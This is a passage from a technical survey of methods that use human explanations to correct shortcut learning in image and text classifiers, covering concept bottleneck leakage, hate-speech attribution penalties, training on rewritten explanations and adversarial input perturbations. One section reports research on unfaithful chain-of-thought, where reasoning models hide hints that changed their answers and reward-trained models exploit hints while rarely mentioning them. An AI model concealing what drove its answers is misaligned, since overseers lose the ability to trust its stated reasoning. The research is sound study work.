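The first term makes each direction fit its own concept labels. The rows of C are the directions, CCᵀ contains the cosines between them, and I is what CCᵀ would equal if the directions were all perpendicular. If α is too large, the directions become perpendicular but no longer match their concepts.

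One test of the method used a network trained to recognise blonde hair. A timestamp was added to 40% of the blonde portraits and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction improved accuracy slightly on images with timestamps but reduced it sharply on clean ones. When the separated direction was removed instead, the network did well on both.

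This remedy requires labels for the shortcut and for every concept that needs protection, because it does not protect unlabelled concepts. Erogullari and colleagues had 42 labelled concepts, including the timestamp and the box. The remedy also assumes that the network represents concepts along directions at right angles to each other. If two concepts' directions actually overlap, forcing them apart may leave part of the shortcut in place.

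Delzer and Bender's comparison of methods on scarce data included RR-ClArC, P-ClArC and a method that adds altered images to the training data, along with two methods that use no explanations. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the one that adds altered images was the most consistent. Many of the methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and an automatic tool that groups similar heatmaps worked poorly for complex features and for very rare combinations of shortcut and class. Validation sets also contained too few images of the rare combinations, in some cases only two, to choose settings such as the penalty weight reliably.

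### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built into the network, so there is no need to search for directions. A concept predictor scores concepts such as "fur" or "claws", and a label predictor then uses only those scores. If the model calls a cat a dinosaur because it scored "two-legged" at 0.9, a person can set that score to 0 and get a new prediction. This fixes a single prediction without retraining. To make a lasting correction, a person could delete a concept that the label predictor shouldn't use, or penalise its influence.

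Both kinds of correction assume that each score contains only the concept it is named after. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how this assumption fails through leakage, in which concept scores carry extra information about the label. For example, cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so those two concepts don't distinguish them. But a concept predictor can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can then use the difference to identify the animal.

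Leakage can make a correction ineffective. Suppose a person deletes the "patch" concept from a skin classifier. Further training could raise the score for "irregular border" from 0.10 to 0.12 whenever a patch is present. The label predictor could use this small difference to predict "benign", and nothing would look wrong in the list of concepts.

Havasi and colleagues measured the effect using photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts. "Soft" models pass the scores on as probabilities, and "hard" models pass on only zeros and ones. The weight in the table sets how much concept errors count in training relative to label errors. Concept accuracy is the percentage of images for which the model gets every concept right.

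| Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, parts trained separately | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, trained together, concept weight 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, trained together, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, each concept predicted using the earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With a weight of 0.01, the model almost never got all the concepts right, yet it identified the species more often than most of the other models. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the scores with the true concept values, soft models whose label predictor had been trained on predicted scores became less accurate, because the replacement erased the extra information that had leaked into the scores. Hard models improved, as did soft models whose two parts had been trained separately.

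Hard concepts can't pass on small differences in probability, and predicting each concept from the earlier ones recovers most of the accuracy lost by using them. Stammer and colleagues' model has a similar safeguard, since it rounds the shape, size and colour entries in its table to zeros and ones. But rounding doesn't control how the concept predictor detects a concept. If patches usually appear beside lesions with regular borders, the concept predictor can use the patch to decide that the border is regular, and the label predictor will still receive a valid "1".

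Hard models also do badly when the list of concepts is too short to determine the label. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. A shortcut can enter this channel, but the channel is separate from the named concepts, and the model can make predictions without it.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the natural remedies for leakage don't fully work, and that adding more concepts can make it worse. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that randomly chosen concepts are very likely to preserve the information needed to separate the classes once there are enough of them relative to the number of dimensions in the network's representation of the image. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore little evidence that the concepts mean what their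 names suggest. The paper instead spreads the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions, each of which can use only a few.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model by how much more information their predicted concepts carried about the label than the true concepts did. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and the lowest-scoring model scored 0.002. But that model predicts the label from the image rather than its concepts, so its concepts are unlikely to carry extra information, and correcting them might not change the prediction.

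## Corrections to the explanations of language models

A person correcting a text classifier can mark the words it wrongly relied on, without having to draw a mask over pixels or search the activations for a direction. Many language models can also explain an answer in sentences, which a person can rewrite. Training usually penalizes the attribution to the marked words, which is computed from the prediction itself. A rewritten explanation is instead a target for text that the model produces in addition to its answer, so it constrains the answer much less.

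### Reducing the effect of group names

Hate-speech classifiers often treat words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as signs of hatred. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on labelled posts to detect hate speech. Their model classified a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, for example, as hate speech.

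Unlike a coloured patch, a group name is part of the real evidence. Hate speech attacks groups, so the classifier needs the name together with its context. Kennedy and colleagues therefore penalise the average effect, over many contexts, of each group name w in a post x.

1. Replace the words next to w with alternatives sampled from a language model, keeping the rest of the post.
2. For each version, compute s, the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate".
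3. Mask out w and compute s again.
4. Average the differences to get φ(w), the importance of the name.

The loss is then L = L_prediction + α Σ φ(w)², where α is the penalty weight. Suppose a name raises s by 3 in one of four sampled contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other three. Its φ is zero, so the loss does not penalise the classifier for using the name in combination with its neighbours. A simpler version, plain occlusion, masks the word but keeps its real neighbours. If the post contains the first context, this version gives a penalty of 9α.

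Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. They tested the classifiers on held-out posts and on news articles containing the group names, and they assumed that all the articles were harmless. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent.

| Method | Gab: F1 | Gab: accuracy on news | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: accuracy on news |
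|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| Sampled contexts, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Sampled contexts, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

With α = 1, the classifier trained on Gab raised a false alarm on 10% of the news articles instead of 22%. Deleting the names worked equally well on the news, but the share of hateful Gab posts that the classifier found fell from 67% to 60%, compared with 69% under the penalty. The F1 scores matter because a classifier that never predicted hatred would score 100% on the news. The sampled-context penalty changed F1 only slightly, within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that it reduced false alarms with little or no loss in F1.

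The penalty also changed which words mattered most. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the importance ranking, while "infection" rose 2,556 and "poisoned" rose 357. "Stayed" and "alive" also entered the top twenty, though neither is obviously connected with hatred.

### Word penalties on shifted data

Kennedy and colleagues corrected one known fault, while Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, asked whether penalties on word importance help more generally when the test data differ from the training data. Their loss has the usual form, with λ = 1. People mark each word 1 if it supports the correct label and 0 otherwise, and the loss compares these marks with the model's attributions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

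They compared three explainers: the input gradient multiplied by the input, the attention weights in the model's last layer (which set how much each word draws on the others), and a separately trained explainer. They combined these with six ways of measuring disagreement. Most, such as the absolute or squared error, penalize any marked word that scores below 1. The order loss requires only that each marked word score at least as high as the highest-scoring unmarked word. If the marked word "great" scores 0.6 and the highest unmarked score is 0.8, the order loss adds (0.6/0.8 − 1)² = 0.0625, falling to zero once "great" reaches 0.8.

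In the main experiment, the models learned to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. Joshi and colleagues then tested them on other kinds of review. The table shows some of the results, as percent accuracy over three runs.

| Explainer and loss | Short film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient × input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
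| Same, with marks from a word list | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Gradient × input, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| Trained explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

The methods score about the same in the first column, but their scores in the last span more than 20 points. Someone who chose a penalty by its accuracy on familiar data could easily pick a harmful one. The best choice also depended on the task. The order loss did badly on reviews, but in natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46 to 55, the largest gain.

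A second test used film reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. Without a penalty, the model classified a review and all its edited versions correctly in 73.9% of cases. The gradient penalty with absolute error raised this to 81.5% using marks on individual reviews, and to 83.5% using a list of about 170,000 words from existing sentiment dictionaries instead. So a general list can replace a lot of marking. The list did worse on short artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation or typing errors, where only one of the six penalties using it had a lower average failure rate than no penalty.

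How much highlighting the method needs is unclear. Highlighting the words in a review took people about 110 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for labelling a new one. Joshi and colleagues report that half an hour of highlighting (16 reviews) improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 reviews). On the edited reviews, however, the two were similar only because neither changed the result by more than half a point. More highlighting didn't reliably help. With highlighting on a random 15% of the training reviews, the model did worse on all three unfamiliar datasets than with none.

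Joshi and colleagues also tried to correct hate-speech classifiers, but most of their penalties made the problem worse. They measured how far the false-alarm rate for posts with each group name was from the overall rate, and summed the differences. On Stormfront, the total was 1.11 without a penalty, between 1.39 and 2.18 with four of the penalties, and 0.56 with the order loss. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that they marked the group names as unimportant and every other word as important. The squared error then also pushes up the scores of words like "the" and "of", whereas the penalty of Kennedy and colleagues applies only to the group names.

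Later work has not produced a reliable method. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that training a model's attention on human-marked words could improve classification in a new domain, but not consistently across tasks and models. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) evaluates such training by plausibility, which does not test whether the model relies on the marked words.

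### Checking the penalty by swapping names

Replacing "black" with "white" in a text and seeing how far the predicted probability moves is a simple, direct way to measure a model's reliance on such words. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this for race, gender and religion in comments labelled toxic or harmless. They penalised the attribution on group words, computed with several explainers.

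The penalties reduced the effect of swapping racial terms. They also consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed, with little loss of accuracy. Earlier work by Dimanov and colleagues (2020) found that suppressing sensitive features could harm both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the penalty weight by a combination of accuracy and fairness instead of accuracy alone. They chose it separately for each fairness measure, so a single model may not show all the improvements.

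As with images, the explainer used in training became less useful afterwards. When Wang and colleagues penalised attention weights, those weights became much worse at identifying predictions that depended on group words. Occlusion and explainers based on the size of the gradient remained reliable. No explainer consistently matched the swap test on a validation set at choosing the fairest of several models, and the swap test often needed less computation.

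Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to name the five words that best accounted for each of its own classifications. When it named a group word, swapping names changed the predicted probability by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 1.5 points when it did not. The average change was 5.0 points in the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on group words, and 0.1 points in the other half. The words the model named therefore gave some information about its reliance on group words, but much less than the gradients did.

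### A loss on a rewritten explanation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose a person rewrites the model's explanation as the tokens e₁ to e_T. The loss is then:

L = L_answer + λ L_explanation

- L_answer = −log p(correct answer)
- L_explanation = −(1/T) Σ log p(e_t | all the text before e_t)

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) uses this form to train a small model on explanations from a larger one. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) also uses it, but includes the second term only if the larger model's answer matches the true label, which keeps arguments for wrong answers out of the training data.

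The formula's second term measures only how well the model reproduces some text. It doesn't measure which parts of the input determine the answer, even though the formula looks like an explanation penalty. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes training data in which every offensive post mentions a username and no harmless post does. A model could, for example, learn this shortcut and give its answer before its explanation.

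1. The model receives a sexist post with a username and assigns "offensive" a probability of 0.99. The answer loss is 0.01.
2. It then explains that the post is offensive because it targets a user. A person rewrites this to say that the post belittles women. The new text is unlikely under the model, with an average loss of, say, 2 per token.
3. Training makes the new text more likely after this post and this answer, and the explanation loss falls to 0.2.
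4. With λ = 1, the total loss has fallen from 2.01 to 0.21, and the username can still determine the answer.

The explanation could not influence the answer because the model wrote it afterwards. The same parameters produce both, so training on the explanation may change later answers, for better or worse, but the loss doesn't require them to change. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles for systems that people correct through explanations. In this example, the person would see their own reasoning repeated in the explanation for the next sexist post and could reasonably conclude that the system had honoured their feedback.

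If the explanation comes first, the model predicts the answer from both the post and the explanation, so the explanation can influence the answer. But since the username predicts the label perfectly in training, the model can reach an answer loss of 0.01 while ignoring the explanation. Even if the answer follows from the explanation, it can still depend on the username, because the username may lead the model to write an explanation suited to an offensive post.

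Some systems prevent the model from ignoring the explanation by using two components, one that writes it and one that answers from the explanation alone. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) cites evidence that such pipelines are less accurate than single models and give worse explanations. The username can also still influence what the first component writes. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* instead requests the answer and the explanation separately, so the model can answer without producing an explanation.

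*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) shows how much the order of explanation and answer matters. It trained three small language models on explanations that were either intact or had their words shuffled into nonsense. When the explanation followed the answer, average accuracy over nine combinations of model and dataset was 73.2% with intact explanations and 72.0% with shuffled ones. When the explanation came first, shuffling cut accuracy from 69.9% to 32.7%. Text before the answer can therefore affect it, but this drop doesn't prove that the model follows the reasoning in an intact explanation.

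A model's explanation can also depend only weakly on its answer. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) gives examples of a model producing the same explanation for two different labels. An additional loss made the explanations depend on the label, but this only helps the explanation fit the answer, regardless of how the model reached that answer.

### When training on explanations reduced reliance on shortcuts

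A loss may change the model's answer even if it doesn't require a change. The main experiments used explanations that people had written in advance for the correct answers, so they test this kind of training but not corrections of a model's own mistakes.

Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, to write an explanation and then an answer. Each training set had 1,000 examples in which a shortcut, such as sentence length or the tense of the first verb, matched the label perfectly. The test sets kept their natural mix of examples. The table shows averages over four shortcuts, including the correlation between the model's predictions and the shortcut, which is a fairly direct sign of how much the model relies on it.

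| Task | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with explanations | Correlation, answers only | Correlation, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sensible sentence | 91.9% | 91.7% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Checking claims | 69.1% | 79.1% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Natural language inference | 71.4% | 84.4% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Detecting offensive posts | 67.9% | 70.4% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Explanations helped most where the model had relied heavily on the shortcut, but they did not always end that reliance. When longer posts were the offensive ones in training, the correlation between the model's predictions and length fell only from 0.77 to 0.67, and accuracy stayed close to chance at 53%. In a test on one task, explanations helped only when the correlation between shortcut and label in the training data exceeded about 0.8. Without a shortcut, they lowered accuracy by one to four points on three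 of the four tasks.

Ludan and colleagues then gave each example an explanation from a different example with the same label. On two tasks, these irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the real ones. About a quarter of the gain therefore didn't depend on the explanation fitting the example. The average correlation with the shortcut was even closer to zero than with real explanations, but only because strong positive and negative correlations cancelled out.

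Ross, Peters and Marasović put the explanation after the answer and obtained weaker results. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on natural language inference and commonsense questions. With 1,000 inference examples, training on explanations raised the accuracy of BART-large, one of the larger models, by 2.0 points on test examples where common shortcuts give the wrong answer, while training on explanations taken from other examples lowered it by 2.5 points. The content of the explanations mattered even though they couldn't influence the answer directly, which suggests that they acted through the parameters shared between answering and explaining.

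With more training data, explanations often made the models rely more on shortcuts. On inference, every model except BART-large got worse on some of the tests. The type of explanation mattered too. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART-large's score on the hard examples by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7. Cutting the second type to the same maximum length as the first still left a loss of 1.7 points. These results are discouraging for corrections that only say what is wrong.

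Several differences could explain why Ludan and colleagues got better results. They put the explanation first, but they also used a far larger model, a perfect shortcut and only 1,000 examples. Both teams found that larger models benefited more. With the smallest version of GPT-3, the average gain in accuracy was 1.8 points instead of 6.9, and explanations lowered its accuracy by 13 points when there was no shortcut. No experiment here changes only the order and measures reliance on the shortcut.

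Stating the correction in the prompt is easier than training on it, but seems less effective. *SpurLens* (2025) tested models that take both images and text on pictures with misleading backgrounds. Asking the models to reason step by step, telling them to avoid background cues, and even listing the likely cues all did little to narrow the performance gap between pictures with and without those cues.

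### How far stated reasoning reflects what determines the answer

Many recent language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text included everything that affected the answer, a person could find any shortcut the model used by reading it. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and select the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

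Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the affected answers, and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

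These percentages depend partly on how the text is classified. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements in a keyword count, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though final answers are also usually shorter and so have less room for acknowledgements. Either way, someone who corrects only the explanation in the final answer may never see the relevant evidence in the reasoning text.

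The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes justified answers that came from an unstated bias, and sometimes used plainly illogical steps to reach a solution. Models trained to reason at length did better but still showed both faults.

Whether a model mentions a cue may also depend on whether the cue is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, shortcuts would be harder to find in a model's explanations, because they are helpful cues throughout training.

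Training can bring a model's stated reasoning closer to what determined its answer or move it further away. Young cites one method of fine-tuning for consistent reasoning that narrowed this gap. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes taught models to exploit hints, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training applied to visible reasoning can also change the text without changing the model's behavior.

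## Training on altered inputs

A correction can change the training data instead of penalising the explanation. If someone marks a coloured patch as irrelevant, software can alter the patch in copies of the photograph and keep the label. The network trains on these copies with the ordinary prediction loss, which rises if altering the patch moves the prediction away from the label. Because this loss doesn't include the explanation, the network can't lower it by changing only its heatmap.

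### Counterexamples

CAIPI, the interactive method of Teso and Kersting, makes such copies whenever a person finds a correct prediction with a wrong explanation. For each component that the person marks, such as a word or an image region, the software makes c copies of the example. In each copy, it does one of three things to the marked component:

- fills it with random content;
- gives it a different value;
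- swaps in the same component from another training example of the same class.

With c = 5, marking three words adds 15 counterexamples. The method works with any model that accepts more training data. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the counterexamples less weight if the corrections are unreliable.

The three options aren't equally safe. In Decoy Fashion-MNIST, every training picture of a shirt has a square of the same shade, so swapping in the square from another shirt changes nothing. Giving the squares random shades weakens the link between shade and label.

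Counterexamples can change how much weight a linear classifier gives an irrelevant feature. Suppose an example has a value of 1 for both a relevant feature and an irrelevant one, and its score, w₁ + w₂, must be at least 1. A support vector machine chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that meet its constraints, here w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. A counterexample with the irrelevant feature changed to −1 adds the constraint w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both constraints are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the irrelevant feature no longer affects the score.

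The effect of counterexamples on real classifiers depended on the type of model. Teso and Kersting used the 5×5-pixel images in which either the corners or the top-middle pixels are enough to determine the class. Counterexamples had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which learned both rules. They clearly affected a version that penalises absolute instead of squared weights and therefore uses fewer features. This version preferred the top-middle rule but moved towards the corners when the corrections favoured them.

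On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, a small neural network scored 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample per training image. With more counterexamples, it passed the 85% that Teso and Kersting obtained with the penalty on input gradients. One counterexample per image leaves much of the shortcut in place, because the original images stay in the training set. If each counterexample gets one of the ten shades at random, the shade matches the label in 55% of the enlarged set. With five counterexamples per image, it matches in 25%.

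Teso and Kersting also tested CAIPI on posts from two discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. A feature-selection algorithm chose the relevant words, and a simulated user made the corrections. The words that LIME highlighted matched the relevant words better with corrections than without, which shows that the explanations became more plausible under ideal feedback.

Altering the marked part may not be enough when a shortcut appears in only one class, as the patches do in the ISIC photographs. Painting skin over the patches produces benign images without them, so the network learns that a lesion can be benign without a patch. But every image that still has a patch is benign, so the network can still classify any lesion with a patch as benign. The training set also needs malignant lesions with patches, which correcting benign images doesn't produce.

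*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies CAIPI to photographs of people. It uses segmentation masks to locate the irrelevant regions and adds k transformed copies of each selected image to the training set. It selects images with highly confident predictions as well as uncertain ones, which makes it less likely to miss problems in the confident predictions than selecting by uncertainty alone.

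### Hiding one part of the input

A mask of the relevant parts allows a simpler change to the data, which is to hide everything else. Ying and colleagues use two losses of this kind alongside the ordinary prediction loss:

- L_sufficiency = −log p(correct label | relevant part only)
- L_uncertainty = Σ_k (1/N) log((1/N) / p_k), with p_k computed from the irrelevant part only

N is the number of classes and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The Sufficiency loss trains the network to predict the correct class from the relevant part of the input. The Uncertainty loss trains it to give every class the same probability when that part is missing.

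For the skin classifier, Sufficiency trains the network to diagnose the lesion with the patch hidden. Like a counterexample without the patch, it doesn't stop the network from using the patch when one is visible. Uncertainty does this by penalizing confident predictions from the patch alone. If the network is given a patch without a lesion, the Uncertainty loss is 1.61 when it assigns "benign" a probability of 0.99 and zero when it assigns 0.5.

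Ying and colleagues tested both losses on questions about computer-generated scenes. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test set and on the relevant objects alone. The last column gives the average probability the network gave its prediction when it saw only irrelevant objects, where lower is better. All values are percentages.

| Training | Shifted test set | Relevant part only | Confidence on irrelevant part |
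|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.8 | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Random parts hidden | 39.1 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| Sufficiency, human masks | 40.9 | 76.9 | 81.4 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

Hiding random parts of the scene, which uses no human information, also produced more than half of Sufficiency's gain on the shifted test set. The method made the network much more confident when only irrelevant objects were visible. Training had rewarded confident answers when much of the scene was missing, and nothing in the loss trained the network to be less confident when the relevant objects were hidden.

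Uncertainty had the opposite side effect, cutting accuracy on the relevant part from 48.8% to 10.8%. Ying and colleagues hid objects by replacing their features with a list of −1s, and the network may have learned to give an unsure answer whenever it detected this placeholder. When they used Uncertainty together with Sufficiency, accuracy on the relevant part stayed at about 78% and confidence on the irrelevant part fell to 42%.

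The choice of what fills the hidden area can greatly affect accuracy. Ying and colleagues compared two earlier methods that combine a gradient penalty with a form of Sufficiency. One shuffles the irrelevant features and the other covers them with random noise. On a set of natural photographs, accuracy after a shift was 18.0% with shuffling, 29.3% with noise and 28.8% with no correction. In the 2026 benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues, Sufficiency worked best for shortcuts that a mask could separate from the object, and Uncertainty was the least reliable of the four losses.

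### Why a gradient of zero can mislead

Altering inputs has another advantage over a gradient penalty, because it tests what happens away from the original training points. Consider a model with two inputs, where x₁ describes the lesion and x₂ is 1 if a patch is present and 0 if not:

f = x₁ + 3x₂² − 2x₂³

The slope in x₂ is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both 0 and 1. Every training photograph has one of these two values, so the gradient penalty on the patch is zero. Yet moving x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, because the slope is positive between those values, where the penalty is not computed.

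Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse this problem using a Gaussian process, a method that fits a function on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A setting called the length scale determines how far "nearby" extends, and a long length scale gives a smooth function. Let r be the expected value of 1/length², so that a small r means strong smoothing. Heo and colleagues fix the slope in x₂ at zero at every training point, as a perfect gradient penalty would, and derive this bound for a change of δ in x₂:

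f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δr · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Θ omits constant factors. According to the theorem, the change grows with r, so r must be small for the function to be insensitive to x₂ everywhere. A Gaussian process could have a long length scale for x₂ alone, but a deep network has no separate control for each feature, only general smoothing such as weight decay.

The theorem can't hold as written for every dataset. If all the labels are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and moving x₂ changes nothing, but the bound requires a positive change. The hidden factors depend on the labels, so the result is better read as a description of how the possible change scales with r than as proof that a gradient penalty must fail.

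Their experiment with a three-layer network supports that reading. The data had two inputs, one of them irrelevant. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary ignored the irrelevant input at each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. For a two-layer network, Heo and colleagues derive a similar result in which the possible change grows with the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

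The alternative is to train the network to give the right answer when the irrelevant features change. For this kind of training, Heo and colleagues derive an upper bound:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2 · g · r · d · f_max

Here g is the largest distance along x₂ from any possible input to the nearest one on which the trained model has a small loss, d is the largest distance along x₂ from any possible input to a training point, and f_max is the largest output. If r, d and f_max are all 1, the bound allows a change of 1 when g is 0.5, but only 0.1 when g is 0.05. Better coverage of the irrelevant values can therefore replace smoothing, though the bound doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it.

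### Three ways to perturb the marked features

Heo and colleagues add the loss on the worst permitted change to the ordinary loss:

L = ℓ(x, y) + α · max ℓ(x + ε·m, y), with every |ε_d| ≤ κ

The function ℓ is the prediction loss and α is a weight. The mask m has ones on the irrelevant features, so the perturbation ε leaves the relevant ones unchanged. The radius κ limits how much each irrelevant feature can change. Finding the true maximum is usually too hard when the model is a neural network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations.

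**Avg-Ex** adds random noise to the marked features several times and averages the losses. This is similar to CAIPI's random counterexamples, but Avg-Ex draws new noise at each training step.

**PGD-Ex** uses projected gradient descent to search for a particularly harmful change to the marked features. It repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the loss, keeping each within κ of its original value. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can still miss the worst change. Teso and Kersting had already suggested generating only adversarial counterexamples, because many random ones have no influence on the model.

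**IBP-Ex** uses interval bound propagation to cover all permitted changes at once. It lets each marked feature vary by up to κ in either direction and calculates the resulting range for each unit in the network. The loss combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class.

For example, suppose the "benign" score is lesion + 2 · patch, the "malignant" score is always 1.5, and both inputs equal 1. The benign score is 3, and the ordinary loss is 0.20. With κ = 1, the patch can range from 0 to 2, so the benign score can range from 1 to 5. IBP-Ex uses the lowest benign score, 1, which gives a loss of 0.97. Training can lower this loss by making the model rely more on the lesion and less on the patch.

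The calculation treats the units' ranges as independent, so the ranges become too wide as they pass through more layers. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, although they used it on a seven-layer network. On the skin photographs, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the gradient penalty (2.3). PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long, or 7.0 times with a gradient penalty.

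The radius has to be large enough to include values that change the output substantially. In the cubic example, lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.9 changes the output by only 0.028, while lowering it to 0.5 changes it by 0.5. Heo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with PGD-Ex on their version of Decoy MNIST, where accuracy rose from 19.1% with a radius of 0.1 to 62.5% with a radius of 1 and 67.6% with a radius of 3, then fell to 57.0% with a radius of 5.

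### Results on digits and plants

That version of Decoy MNIST is much harder than the original. Each image has a digit in one half and a colour that reveals the label in the other, replacing the original's small grey square. Which half holds the digit varies randomly. In the test images, the colour corresponds to a different digit. Heo and colleagues made the change because every method did equally well on the original.

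The table shows average accuracy over the classes and accuracy in the worst group, as percentages over three runs. The groups are the ten digits, the two classes of plant image (healthy and diseased), and, for ISIC, the combinations of diagnosis and patch that occur in the data.

| Method | Average: Decoy MNIST | Plants | ISIC | Worst group: Decoy MNIST | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
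| No correction | 15.1 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 96.9 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 96.9 | 81.7 | 78.4 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

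On Decoy MNIST, models trained with either the gradient penalty or PGD-Ex alone misclassified about 30% of the digits, while those trained with both misclassified 3%. Accuracy with both wasn't very sensitive to the penalty weight, staying between 91.6% and 96.9% for weights from 0.1 to 5. Heo and colleagues chose settings using validation images whose colours were mismatched like those in the test images, and someone without shifted data couldn't do this.

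To explain the gain from combining methods, they measured each network's gradients on the colour and on the digit. The gradient penalty reduced the colour's gradient to 0.0023, compared with 6.7 for IBP-Ex. But it also reduced the digit's gradient, so the colour's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's, compared with 5% for IBP-Ex. The penalty was better at lowering the colour's absolute gradient, IBP-Ex was better at lowering it relative to the digit's, and the combination achieved both.

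PGD-Ex also worked well with other explanation penalties on these images. Adding it to a penalty on Integrated Gradients raised accuracy from 26.7% to 80.5%, and adding it to CDEP raised accuracy from 14.5% to 84.8%. But with a transformer and a penalty on attention, the combination scored 63.1%, slightly less than PGD-Ex alone (64.6%).

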